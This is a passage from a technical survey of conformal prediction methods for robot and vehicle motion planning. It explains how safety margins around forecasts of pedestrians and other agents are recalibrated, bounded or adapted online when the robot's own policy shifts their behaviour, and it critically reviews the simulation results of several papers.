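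They proved that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage with an informative prediction set in every environment. Their proof uses two environments that respond almost identically to any forecaster but settle at opposite ends. A robot version would have one crowd with T(r) = r + 0.01 up to a limit of 1.5 metres, and another with T(r) = r − 0.01 down to 0.3. A round at any margin looks nearly the same in both crowds, but recalibration leads to 1.5 metres in one and 0.3 in the other. A car could still use 1.5 metres in both if the engineer knew the limit and the planner could find a path. Their proof has no equivalent choice, because the outcome is yes or no and the correct sets in the two environments don't overlap.

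When feedback is strong, Mahrous and Di Pietro propose limiting how much the forecasts change decisions, since more data won't help. When it is weaker, they retrain until the forecaster is near its stable point, then collect fresh data and calibrate once. This works because people in their setting react to the forecaster, and the final calibration doesn't change their behaviour further. A robot's final calibration does, because changing the margin changes the robot's policy.

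The last round can therefore serve only as a check that the margin in use is large enough. If the margin were exactly at the fixed point, sampling error would make this check fail about half the time, so the car needs a slightly larger margin. An engineer who repeats the check after several rounds and stops at the first success is also more likely to accept too small a margin because of a lucky sample.

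### Tests with two and three vehicles

Binny and Dixit tested their method in simulation. Vehicles started on a circle, mostly heading for the opposite side, and forecast one another's paths with a neural network. Only one vehicle planned with a margin in the two-vehicle test, but all three did in the three-vehicle test.

The baseline calibrated once, on 1,000 episodes driven without a margin. The iterative method split the same number of episodes into four rounds of 250. A second version also retrained the forecaster in every round, on separate episodes. In the table, "miss" is the share of all test cases and look-ahead distances where a vehicle's real position fell outside the margin. Success, measured over 200 test runs, means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

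| Method | Missed (two vehicles, 15% allowed) | Collided | Succeeded | Missed (three vehicles, 10% allowed) | Collided | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated in rounds | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, forecaster retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

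With two vehicles, calibrating once gave a margin that was far too wide. No vehicles collided, but 9.5% of runs failed, some because the vehicles blocked each other. Recalibrating reduced failures to 3.5%, and with 200 runs each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In successive rounds, the margin failed to cover 0.2%, 16.6%, 12.3% and 12.4% of cases. As in the alternating example, it was too wide, then slightly too narrow, then close to the target. In the narrow round, 6.5% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none in the round before.

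With three vehicles, the same one-time calibration gave a margin that was much too small and missed 40.4% of cases instead of 10%. An engineer therefore can't assume that skipping the later rounds errs on the side of caution. Recalibrating reduced the misses to 11.0%, which is within the noise expected from 250 calibration episodes. It did not raise the success rate, and the average trip lengthened from 11.0 to 13.3 seconds. The success rate rose to 97% only when the forecaster also learned from the new behaviour.

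The three-vehicle result is weaker evidence about policy-induced shift than it appears from the miss rates, because all three vehicles added margins and updated them together. The other two were therefore changing their own policies as well as reacting to the robot's. This is closer to a company recalibrating its whole fleet than to a robot moving among others its operator doesn't control. Binny and Dixit have not yet tried the method on physical robots.

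### An unstable fixed point

In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the margins met the stopping rule around round 4. Binny and Dixit concluded that the fixed point is unstable because, when they continued, the margins began to swing again by growing amounts. Round 2 had given the best balance, with 9.8% of cases missed and 1.5% of runs ending in a collision, and many of the later margins were close to those of round 2.

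If that is correct, the theorem does not apply to this experiment. A combined sensitivity below 1 would have pulled the margins back towards the fixed point, with or without averaging. The stopping rule did not detect the problem because margins also change little when they pass close to an unstable fixed point.

Binny and Dixit tried giving the new margin weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the swings were strongest at 0.9. A steeply falling T behaves this way. If its slope is −1.3, a weight of 0.9 gives an averaged slope of −1.07, so the swings grow, while a weight of 0.8 gives −0.84, so they die out. The real system is more complicated, because each of the three vehicles has a separate margin for each of ten look-ahead distances, and all thirty margins influence one another. Sampling error from 250 episodes per round also keeps the margins moving, but it would not by itself make the swings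 grow.

Before relying on a settled margin, an engineer can check whether it is stable by driving one more round with a slightly wider one. If widening the margin by 5 centimetres lowers the required margin by more than 5 centimetres, the settled margin is unstable when the engineer recalibrates without averaging. The wider margin is then more than large enough, so the car can keep it.

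## Widening the margin to cover the next policy's effect

Repeated recalibration can leave the car with too small a margin until the process converges. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues enlarge each new margin by the most that the change of policy could add to the scores, aiming to make the margin large enough in every round.

The engineer starts with a margin already known to be large enough, such as 2 metres, and repeats four steps:

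1. Drive a round of episodes with the current margin r and score each one.
2. Calculate the calibrated value q, which covers at least 90% of episodes under the current policy, with confidence 1−δ.
3. Work out how much the scores could rise when the car changes to the policy it would follow with the new margin.
4. Set the new margin r′ to at least q plus that rise, and drive the next round with it.

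Steps 3 and 4 use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues published in 2022 for data that an adversary may have altered. If no alteration can raise a score by more than M, any score that was within q is within q + M after the alteration, so a margin of q + M has at least the coverage that q had. Here the alteration is the car's change of policy. In the earlier example, where a new policy added 5 centimetres to every score, M would be 5 centimetres.

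### From the car's commands to the pedestrian's path

To find M, imagine the same pedestrian in two episodes. The starting position, intentions and random events are identical, but the car follows the old policy in one episode and the new policy in the other. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that both the car's and the pedestrian's motion are Lipschitz. This means that a small change in positions or commands changes the next position by at most a constant times as much. Five constants describe this:

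- L_Xu is how far the car's next position shifts per unit change in its command, and L_Xx is how much of an existing shift in its position carries over to the next step.
- L_Yx and L_Yu are how far the pedestrian's next position shifts per unit change in the car's position and command.
- L_Yy is how much of an existing shift in the pedestrian's position carries over to the next step.

Adding up the shifts over H steps gives a bound on the car's path and then one on the pedestrian's:

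A = L_Xu × (1 + L_Xx + … + L_Xx^(H−1))

β = (L_Yx × A + L_Yu) × (1 + L_Yy + … + L_Yy^(H−1))

If no command changes by more than u, the car's path shifts by at most A × u and the pedestrian's by at most β × u. A 10-centimetre shift in the pedestrian's position changes the forecast error by at most 10 centimetres, so M = β × u.

The commands change because the margin does. If changing the margin by 1 metre changes no command by more than L_U, scores can rise by at most κ = β × L_U metres per metre of margin. This κ is the *sensitivity bound*, and the new margin must satisfy

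r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The new margin appears on both sides because the allowance depends on the margin it helps to determine.

### Solving for the new margin

The smallest solution has one form for shrinking margins and another for growing ones:

- If q is at most r, then r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).
- If q is above r, then r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ below 1.

The table shows the margins in metres for a car that starts at 2 metres with κ = 0.5 and calibrates without sampling error.

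| Round | Margin, T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r | Required | Margin, T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In both examples, the corrected margin approaches the fixed point of 0.8 metres and is never too small. With T(r) = 0.4 + 0.5r, plain recalibration from 2 metres is also safe, and the correction only slows convergence. With T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r, plain recalibration would have cut the margin from 2 metres to 0.2, and the car would then have needed 1.1 metres, 0.9 more than it had. The engineer doesn't know in advance whether T rises or falls with r, so the rule allows for the steepest fall that κ permits. In the second example T falls exactly that steeply, so the margin reaches 0.8 metres in one step.

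The shrinking formula is a weighted average of the old margin and the calibrated one, with weight 1/(1 + κ) on the calibrated margin. Binny and Dixit also took a weighted average, but they chose the weights by trial. Here κ determines the weight, and the resulting margin is large enough if κ is correct.

The formula for growing the margin can be written as r′ = r + (q − r)/(1 − κ). If q is 10 centimetres above the current margin, the margin grows by 20 centimetres when κ = 0.5 and by 1 metre when κ = 0.9. When κ is 1 or more, there is no solution, because each extra centimetre of margin could raise the requirement by a centimetre or more.

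With exact calibration and a correct κ, a car that starts with a large enough margin never needs the growing formula. In practice, sampling error sometimes puts q above r, and the growing formula changes the margin more than the shrinking formula does for the same gap between q and r. For κ = 0.6, the margin grows by 5 centimetres when q is 2 centimetres above it, but shrinks by only 1.25 centimetres when q is 2 centimetres below it. Noise therefore tends to keep the margin somewhat wider than necessary.

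Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved that the margins converge if κ is below 1/3. This condition comes from the growing formula, which can multiply the distance from the fixed point by up to 2κ/(1 − κ). The shrinking formula multiplies it by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for any κ below 1. If a car's margin starts above the fixed point and calibration is exact, the margin will converge even if κ is 0.5 or 0.9. The requirement that κ be below 1/3 matters when calibration is noisy. The theorem then limits the remaining distance to 1/(1 − 3κ) times the calibration error, which is 2.5 times for κ = 0.2 and 10 times for κ = 0.3.

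They also describe a slower method that doesn't need L_U. It tries candidate margins, runs the planner on each, and picks the smallest one that is at least q plus β times the actual change in commands. This helps when a slightly wider margin makes the car pass on the other side of a pedestrian. No reasonable L_U accounts for such a jump, but the search measures the large change in commands and adds a large allowance.

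### Episodes needed in each round

The calibrated value q needs a calibration-conditional guarantee because the car uses it for a whole round. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues get this guarantee with the square-root correction introduced earlier. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the correction is larger than α itself if a round has fewer than 150 episodes, so a round that small can't provide the guarantee. With 200 episodes, q is the 198th smallest score.

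Cherenson and Panagou need fewer episodes because they choose the rank of the score from the exact binomial distribution. This works when (1−α)ⁿ is at most δ, where n is the number of episodes in the round. For the same α and δ, 29 episodes are enough, and with 200 episodes q is the 188th smallest score instead of the 198th. An engineer could also use this rank in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method, provided the episodes in a round are independent.

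The guarantee covers one round at a time. Each round can produce too small a q with probability up to 0.05, so by the union bound, the probability that all of 20 rounds are sound is at least 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0, which guarantees nothing. Since each round uses fresh data, the bound can be improved to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A better solution is to set δ = 0.0025 in each round, which limits the probability that any of the 20 rounds is unsound to 5%. This raises the minimum from 150 episodes per round to 300, or from 29 to 57 with the binomial rank. An unsound round is not necessarily dangerous, since it may cover 88% of episodes instead of 90%.

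### A car and a pedestrian

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on their simulated pedestrian, who moves away from an approaching car. The car had to stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian, and it followed a fixed sequence of commands for 5 seconds without replanning. The forecast deliberately ignored the pedestrian's reaction. Each round had 1,000 episodes, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

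The margin shrank from its large starting value and settled near 0.78 metres. Throughout, the pedestrian stayed within the margin in at least the target share of episodes, and the car kept its distance at least as often. With plain recalibration, which sets the new margin to q, forecast coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin had settled. Two other rules that calibrated only once kept margins of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell almost to zero.

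Coverage fell so sharply partly because the simulated pedestrians move very regularly. Random wandering shifts them by only about 11 centimetres in each direction over 5 seconds. If a closer car pushes everyone a further 30 centimetres from the forecast, nearly every score exceeds the old margin. Real pedestrians vary more, so the same push would probably reduce coverage less.

The near-zero coverage shows that the guarantee failed, but it does not measure how dangerous the car was. In this simulation, the forecast leaves out a reaction that pushes the pedestrian directly away from the car, so many of the misses are probably people who were further away than expected. If pedestrians instead reacted by hurrying across the car's path, there could be just as many misses and far more collisions.

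The search and the closed formula settled at nearly the same margin, 0.80 and 0.78 metres respectively in round 3. The formula uses an upper bound in place of the measured change in commands, so it should never give the smaller margin if κ is correct. Sampling noise or inexact optimisation could explain the 2-centimetre difference, but so could a κ that was slightly too low.

### Six quadcopters

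In the second study, one quadcopter flew among five others that it did not control, with 200 episodes per round. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.6, well outside the range where their theorem guarantees convergence. The margin still fell from 8 metres to 3.82, then to about 1.02 by round 5. A measure of progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and forecast coverage stayed above 90%.

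The convergence is less surprising than it looks because the margin started far above the fixed point. In the first update, q was about 1.31 metres, so the shrinking formula reduced the margin from 8 metres to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres.

No method had a collision, so this experiment can't show that the correction prevents collisions. The corrected rule ended with a smaller margin than the others and made more progress. But the correction disappears once the margin stops changing, so it can't by itself explain the smaller final margin. If plain recalibration had also settled, T must have more than one fixed point, and the corrected rule, which is slower, happened to reach a better one.

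The study's guarantee is also weaker because the team calibrated a separate value for each of the five neighbours and used the largest. This guarantees coverage of each neighbour in 90% of episodes, but by the union bound, it guarantees coverage of all five together in only 50%. Calibrating on the largest error across all the neighbours would have guaranteed 90% for all five together. Measured coverage was high anyway, probably because the team used the 198th smallest of 200 scores, which is a cautious choice.

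### Finding the constants for real people

The guarantee depends on κ, and the formula for β gives a value too large to use. If the car never comes closer than 0.8 metres to the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives β ≈ 190 for the 50 steps of an episode. With that β, changing the car's speed by 1 centimetre per second could move the pedestrian by up to 1.9 metres. But the push at that distance is at most 0.61 metres per second, which can't move the pedestrian more than about 3 metres in 5 seconds, however much the car changes its speed.

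The planner makes this worse, because the car has to change its velocity by at least 2 centimetres per second to move its path 10 centimetres further from the pedestrian within 5 seconds. L_U is therefore at least 0.2 wherever the margin restricts the path, and κ is at least 38, while the growing formula needs κ below 1. For 10 steps instead of 50, β is only about 1.1, so the formula is much more useful for short horizons. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that β grows exponentially with the number of steps and can be far too cautious even for moderate horizons.

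The paper suggests estimating the constants from data instead. The engineer tries a grid of margins, records how the commands and the pedestrian's path change between margins, and uses the steepest slope. The paper cites a result showing that, under mild assumptions about the data, such estimates are valid upper bounds with probability 1−δ_β. The confidence in each round's margin then falls from 1−δ to 1−δ−δ_β.

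This works well in a simulator, which can replay the same pedestrian with the same random numbers. With real people, the engineer never sees how the pedestrian who met a slow car would have walked in front of a fast one. But the safety argument doesn't need pairs of episodes. The new margin is large enough if T(r′) is at most T(r) + κ|r′ − r|, so engineers need only a bound on the slope of T, which they can estimate from whole rounds.

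Estimating the slope is still difficult. If two rounds differ by 20 centimetres in margin and each estimate of T is off by up to 2 centimetres, the slope can be off by 0.2. The slope may also be steeper at distances the car hasn't tried. In the simulation, moving the car 10 centimetres closer changes the push on the pedestrian about eight times as much at 1 metre as at 3 metres. An engineer who estimates κ from cautious driving would therefore get a value too small to keep closer driving safe. Smaller steps help because the engineer can update κ after each round, but each step closer always relies on a slope measured at larger distances.

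People also make choices, which a Lipschitz constant describes badly. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car is more than 3 seconds away and otherwise waits. A tiny change in the car's speed can shorten the gap from 3.01 to 2.99 seconds, so the pedestrian waits instead of crossing. After 5 seconds, someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second is 7 metres from where they would have been, so no useful β covers this pedestrian.

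However, few pedestrians are that close to their threshold. If at most 2% of episodes change in this way and the scores in the rest rise by at most κ|r′ − r|, the engineer can keep coverage at 90% or more by calibrating at 92% and adding the usual allowance. Like Aolaritei and colleagues' measure of shift, this separates small changes in many episodes from large changes in a few, but the engineer now has to estimate the 2% as well as κ.

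### When the robot's own model is wrong

The same feedback can occur without any other agents. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot whose model of its own motion is inaccurate. Its controller uses either a control barrier function, like Gonzales and colleagues' planner, or a control Lyapunov function, which enforces stability instead of safety. The margin allows for the model's error, and the score is the largest error during an episode. The errors depend on where the robot goes, which depends on the controller and therefore on the margin.

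In one example, reusing a calibrated margin makes a safe robot unsafe. A robot moves along a line and must stay at positions x of 0 or more. Its model predicts that a command u gives it velocity u, but its real velocity is −(1 + x)u, so a positive command moves it toward 0 instead of away from it. During calibration, the robot always receives a negative command, so it moves away from 0 in every episode, and the model's errors give a finite margin r.

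The new controller uses that margin, so at x = 0 it requires a command of at least r. Its model predicts that a positive command will move the robot to safety, but the robot instead crosses the boundary at speed r or more, and the model's error there is at least 2r. Widening the margin only makes the robot cross faster. This example is extreme because the model predicts the wrong direction, but it shows why the allowance has to account for how the controller uses the margin. For less extreme cases, the team uses the same two methods as for pedestrians, a search and a closed formula.

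### Teams of robots

Cherenson and Panagou extended the approach to teams in which all the robots recalibrate together. Each class of robots, such as ground vehicles or aircraft, has its own margin, but changing one class's margin can affect every robot's errors, so each calibrated value includes an allowance for the combined change in all the margins. If no set of margins satisfies the requirements, the team returns to its cautious starting margins.

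Each mission has one score per class. For example, if one of five aircraft may exceed its margin, the score is the second-largest error among the five. This allows the robots in a mission to depend on one another in any way, but a mission with 24 robots still provides only one data point per class.

The team tested three tasks in simulation, each with a target of 90% of missions:

| Task | What the margin covers | Sensitivity of each class | Without the allowance for shift |
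|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a load together | Error in lifting force | 0.106 (light drones), 0.324 (heavy drones) | Not reported |
| Moving in formation past obstacles | Error in predicted acceleration | 9.4 (ground), 10.3 (air) | Coverage below target, more robots in collisions after the first update |
| Tracking a moving target | Error in estimated position | 1.6 (ground), 11.6 (air) | Coverage sometimes below target |

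Cherenson and Panagou derived the sensitivities only for the first task, from known limits on the drones' motion and on the errors in their lifting force. In pairs of simulated missions that differed only in their margins, no score changed by more than the derived limit. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margin had fallen from 1.5 to 0.159 newtons for the light drones and to 1.481 for the heavy ones. Coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones. This task comes closest to having a sensitivity bound that an engineer can justify before deployment, but the engineer could set the control rules of all six drones, which nobody can do for pedestrians.

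For the other two tasks, they set the sensitivities without deriving them, so the guarantee depends on an assumption that these experiments don't establish, although coverage did stay above 90%. The sensitivities are also large. For a single class with a sensitivity of 9.4, a calibrated value 0.2 below the margin allows the margin to shrink by only 0.2/10.4, or about 0.02. A margin can't grow when its sensitivity is above 1, so if a calibrated value is above its margin, the team has to return to the starting margins.

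The results without the allowance are the best evidence here that the shift matters for safety as well as forecasts. In the formation task, fewer robots avoided collisions after the first update when the team left the allowance out. A version that kept the margins from the first calibration throughout also did substantially worse.

Another comparison used the single-robot method for inaccurate models, in which each robot updated its margin from its own errors and ignored changes in the others' margins. In the formation task, the aircraft fell below the mission target after the fifth round. Cherenson and Panagou conclude that calibration has to account for the coupling between robots.

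Part of the shortfall arises because the single-robot method calibrates each aircraft to 90%, but a formation mission counts as covered only if all three aircraft stay within their margins. If their errors were independent, this would happen in 0.9³, or 73%, of missions. In the tracking task, only four of five robots had to succeed, which would happen 92% of the time under the same assumption, and the single-robot method fell only briefly below the target for the ground robots. This pattern is consistent with these calculations, so the results don't show how much of the shortfall came from the coupling.

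### Bounding the change in the distribution

An engineer can limit how much the whole distribution of scores changes, rather than how far each score moves, as a sensitivity bound does. A common measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier a score is under the new distribution than under the old, averaged over the new distribution. It is 0 if the distributions are the same. The engineer chooses a limit ε and sets the margin to cover the target share of scores under every distribution whose divergence from the calibration distribution is at most ε.

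The calculation is simple because the worst distribution moves as much probability as ε permits from below the margin to above it. If the old coverage is b, the new coverage z can fall only as far as

z × ln(z/b) + (1−z) × ln((1−z)/(1−b)) ≤ ε

allows. To keep 90% coverage, the engineer has to calibrate at 95% if ε is 0.02, at 99% if it is 0.14, and at 99.9% if it is 0.37. A finite margin at 99.9% takes at least 999 episodes, so larger shifts need more data as well as wider margins.

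KL divergence and sensitivity bounds suit different shifts. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the new policy adds 5 centimetres to each. The KL divergence is 0.125, and an engineer who knows this calibrates at almost 99%, which adds nearly 10 centimetres to the margin. A sensitivity bound of 5 centimetres would add only 5. If the old scores were spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.70 metres, the same shift would give an infinite KL divergence, because some new scores would fall where there were no old ones. But if 2% of pedestrians change their minds and walk several metres from the forecast, a bound on every score has to be that large, while the KL divergence may be tiny.

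Prashar's planner for simulated traffic uses a KL limit and estimates ε while the car is driving. When another vehicle behaves unusually, the planner treats this as a reaction to the car and enlarges the calibration scores by dividing them by 1 − γ × exp(−d²/(2h²)), where d is the distance to the vehicle and γ and h set the strength and reach of the interaction. It then estimates the KL divergence between the original and enlarged scores and widens the margin to match.

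For example, with γ = 0.5 and h = 5 metres, the formula enlarges scores by 43% at a distance of 5 metres and by 7% at 10 metres. The value of ε therefore comes from an assumption about how interaction affects errors, not from observed reactions. If the formula were right, the engineer could just enlarge the margin by 43%. A KL limit protects against other distributions equally far from the calibration data, but it doesn't make the assumed distance more accurate. Unlike Prashar's method, a sensitivity bound also widens the margin before the car changes its policy.

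His tests changed the speeds of the simulated vehicles by up to 20% and added new vehicles near the car every 4 seconds. These disturbances made the traffic less predictable, but they also caused part of the resulting shift, so the tests can't isolate the effect of feedback from the car's plans.

Shifts with outside causes are easier to handle because the engineer can often measure the cause. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues model the distribution of other agents' motion as depending on something observable, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on recordings at different densities, observe the current density, and calibrate on synthetic paths generated for that density. They add an allowance for the difference between the synthetic and real paths. With a policy-induced shift, the observed cause would be the margin itself, and the engineer would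 need recordings of people near robots that had already driven with each candidate margin.

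## Adjusting the margin from errors seen in operation

The methods so far need a realistic simulator, recordings of random actions, rounds of driving with margins that may be wrong, or a bound on how strongly people react. A robot needs none of these if it corrects its margin while it runs, widening it after each forecast error that exceeds it and narrowing it slightly after each one that doesn't. The guarantee is then for *long-run coverage*, the fraction of time steps covered over a long sequence, whereas coverage in the earlier sections mostly counted whole episodes.

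### One miss against nineteen hits

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed the method for data whose distribution changes over time, such as share prices. The target miscoverage α stays fixed, but the robot sets its margin with a working rate αₜ, which changes at every time step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size the engineer chooses. The next margin is the 1 − αₜ₊₁ quantile of the past scores.

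Suppose α = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and the robot has 999 past scores. With a working rate of 0.05, the margin is the 950th smallest score. A miss lowers the rate by 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, so the next margin is the 960th smallest. A hit raises the rate by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so 19 hits undo one miss. The working rate stays level if one step in 20 is a miss, which is the target miss rate.

If the working rate falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite. Six misses in a row are enough to take the rate from 0.05 to below zero. If the rate rises above 1, the margin is empty and every forecast counts as a miss.

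### The bound

Let M be the number of misses in T steps. Adding up all the changes to the working rate gives

αₜ at the end = α₁ + γ(αT − M).

The values in between cancel, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Rearranging it gives the gap between the actual share of misses and the target:

M/T − α = (α₁ − αₜ at the end)/(γT).

The working rate can't drift far. Only a miss lowers it, and no score can exceed an infinite margin, so a rate below zero can only rise. One miss lowers it by less than γ, so it never falls below −γ. By the same reasoning it never rises above 1 + γ. Therefore

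|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT).

For α = α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 96/T. After 1,000 steps the share of misses is within 0.096 of the target, so it could be almost 15%. The bound falls to 0.01 after 9,600 steps, or 40 minutes of driving at four steps per second. For an 11-second crossing, which has 44 steps, the bound is about 2.2, which is no restriction because the share of misses can't differ from the target by more than 1.

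The formula covers both too many misses and too few, but only too many matter for safety. The limit on too many is tighter because the working rate starts close to its floor. The miss rate can exceed its target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT) = 6/T, so a car that starts a crossing with a working rate of 0.05 can have at most eight misses in 44 steps. Those eight steps add up to two seconds, and all of them could come while a pedestrian is directly in front of the car. If the car carries its working rate over from an earlier, calmer crossing and starts at 0.15, the limit is 18 misses.

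Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is nearly the best possible when a good starting rate isn't known. Even if conditions never change and one fixed working rate would give exactly the right coverage, a poor starting rate leaves an error in the average coverage that shrinks only in proportion to 1/T.

### People may react however they like

The derivation uses no probability, only the size of each change and the fact that an infinite margin never misses. The car takes its possible margins from old scores, but the proof doesn't require new scores to resemble them. The bound therefore still holds when pedestrians react to the car's speed, swerves or margin. Even someone who saw each margin before moving and tried to make the forecasts fail couldn't push the long-run share of misses above the bound.

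Adjusting the margin from observed errors also removes the need for a fixed point. The earlier planner required a margin of 0.9 metres when the margin in use was below 0.6 metres, and 0.3 metres otherwise, so recalibrating in rounds never settled. An adaptive margin shrinks slowly until it drops below 0.6 metres, where misses become more common, and then widens again. It never settles either, but the share of misses still averages out at the target.

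The drawback is clearest in the extreme case where every finite margin misses. One miss takes the working rate just below zero, and the margin is then infinite for the next 19 steps while the rate climbs back. The share of misses is exactly 5%, but the car can't plan a path during the other 95% of the steps.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step size makes the bound tighter but the margin more erratic. Raising γ to 0.1 reduces the slack after 1,000 steps from 0.096 to about 0.01, but a single miss then lowers the working rate from 0.05 to −0.045 and makes the margin infinite for the next nine steps. Gibbs and Candès recommend larger steps when conditions change quickly, but warn that large steps can make prediction sets alternate between too small and too large.

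They used γ = 0.005 to predict how much share prices would fluctuate, aiming for 90% coverage. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed error rate clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for instance, coverage with the fixed rate fell during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over 500 trading days at a time, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. Share prices don't respond to one analyst's prediction intervals, so this tests the method only against shifts that the forecasts didn't cause.

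An engineer may not know the right step size in advance. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), describes a method that runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently done best. Many of the robot planners use this method.

### Adaptive margins in a planner

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses adaptive margins with the same kind of replanning as Lindemann and colleagues' earlier work. The margins adapt because the robot's plans change how others move, which margins calibrated in advance don't allow for. The method needs no calibration recordings because it collects its scores during the run.

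A robot can check a forecast for ten steps ahead only after ten steps have passed. Dixit and colleagues therefore keep a separate working rate and a separate list of scores for each look-ahead distance. At every step, the robot compares each person's position with the forecasts it made one step ago, two steps ago and so on, then updates each rate.

For look-ahead distances above one step, this check uses the wrong margin. It compares the error of an old forecast with the current margin, but the planner used the margin set when the forecast was made. Suppose the robot planned with a margin of 0.5 metres, has since widened it to 0.8, and now finds that the old forecast was off by 0.6. The check records a hit, although the 0.5-metre margin was too small. Guo and colleagues avoid this in CoCoNav by storing each margin with its forecast and checking the two together.

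The two checks agree for one-step-ahead forecasts, and the safety guarantee in both papers depends only on those forecasts. Averaged over T steps, Dixit and colleagues' robot keeps its required distance with probability at least 1 − α − (α₁+γ)/(γT).

Their theorem also requires the planner to find a path at every step. But the proof of coverage depends on the margin becoming infinite after too many misses, and no path can keep an infinite distance from anyone. Dixit and colleagues replace infinity with the largest error that is physically possible. For example, if pedestrians can change their velocity by at most 2 metres per second in a quarter of a second, they can end up at most half a metre from a one-step forecast that assumes constant velocity. The guarantee still holds as long as the limit is correct, and a half-metre margin often leaves the planner a path. The limit grows quickly for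 forecasts further ahead.

In practice, they also stop the working rate from falling below zero, which weakens the guarantee. The telescoping sum works because a rate far below zero takes many hits to recover. For example, a robot might have a 5% target, a step size of 0.13 (the largest they used) and a record of the last 30 scores. If every margin below the physical limit fails, each miss resets the rate to zero and only five hits follow before the next miss, so one step in six is a miss instead of one in 20.

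### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each target. The drone planned ten steps ahead at 20 steps per second. The researchers compared adaptive margins with the bootstrap, which estimates forecast error by resampling past errors, and an extended Kalman filter, which estimates it by assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

| Method | Planner feasible (5% target) | Average closest distance | Planner feasible (2.5% target) | Average closest distance |
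|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margins | 80.9% | 2.74 | 83.8% | 2.91 |
| Bootstrap | 90.3% | 4.97 | 87.4% | 14.2 |
| Kalman filter | 97.6% | 4.25 | 97.1% | 5.27 |

When the planner found a solution, every method avoided the frisbee in at least 99.2% of cases. Adaptive margins let the drone pass much closer, which helps in crowded spaces, but with them the planner found no solution in 16% to 19% of cases. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the margin when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

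A nearby drone does not change a frisbee's path, so the experiment tests whether the margin can follow changing forecast errors, but not whether it can handle feedback from the robot's own motion. The only other example, forecasting a swinging double pendulum, has no robot. The one-step margins there missed 0.9% to 2.4% of the time against a 10% target, so they were much wider than necessary.

### When the margins leave no path

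In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tune the coverage level automatically so that the planner always has a feasible path. The engineer therefore does not set the level in advance, and coverage falls when a crowd blocks every cautious path.

Guo and colleagues keep the level and treat the margins as penalties in the planner instead of strict limits, so the optimisation always has an answer. The software then checks that answer against the margins. If the answer fails, the software tries a small set of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down, or braking while turning, and brakes straight ahead if none of them passes. It checks straight-ahead braking too, and if that also fails, it records a step with no certified action.

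The theorem guarantees that the share of steps on which the robot comes too close is at most the sum of the target, a slack term, the share of steps with no certified action, and the share on which the sensors missed someone. If the robot has no certified action on 10% of steps, the guarantee is ten percentage points weaker. The slack term is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only about halves it.

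### Adapting the robot's caution directly

A margin around every forecast can widen for reasons that don't matter to the robot. If the forecaster misjudges someone on the far side of a square, the margin may grow around everybody and block a path that was perfectly safe. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by dropping the margin and adjusting the caution of the decision itself. A number λ sets how boldly the robot acts, and after each step

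λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − lossₜ),

where the loss, between 0 and 1, measures how bad the outcome was, ε is the average loss the engineer accepts, and η is the step size. For instance, the loss could be 1 when someone is within half a metre and 0 otherwise. A forecast error that never brings anyone near the robot then has no effect on λ.

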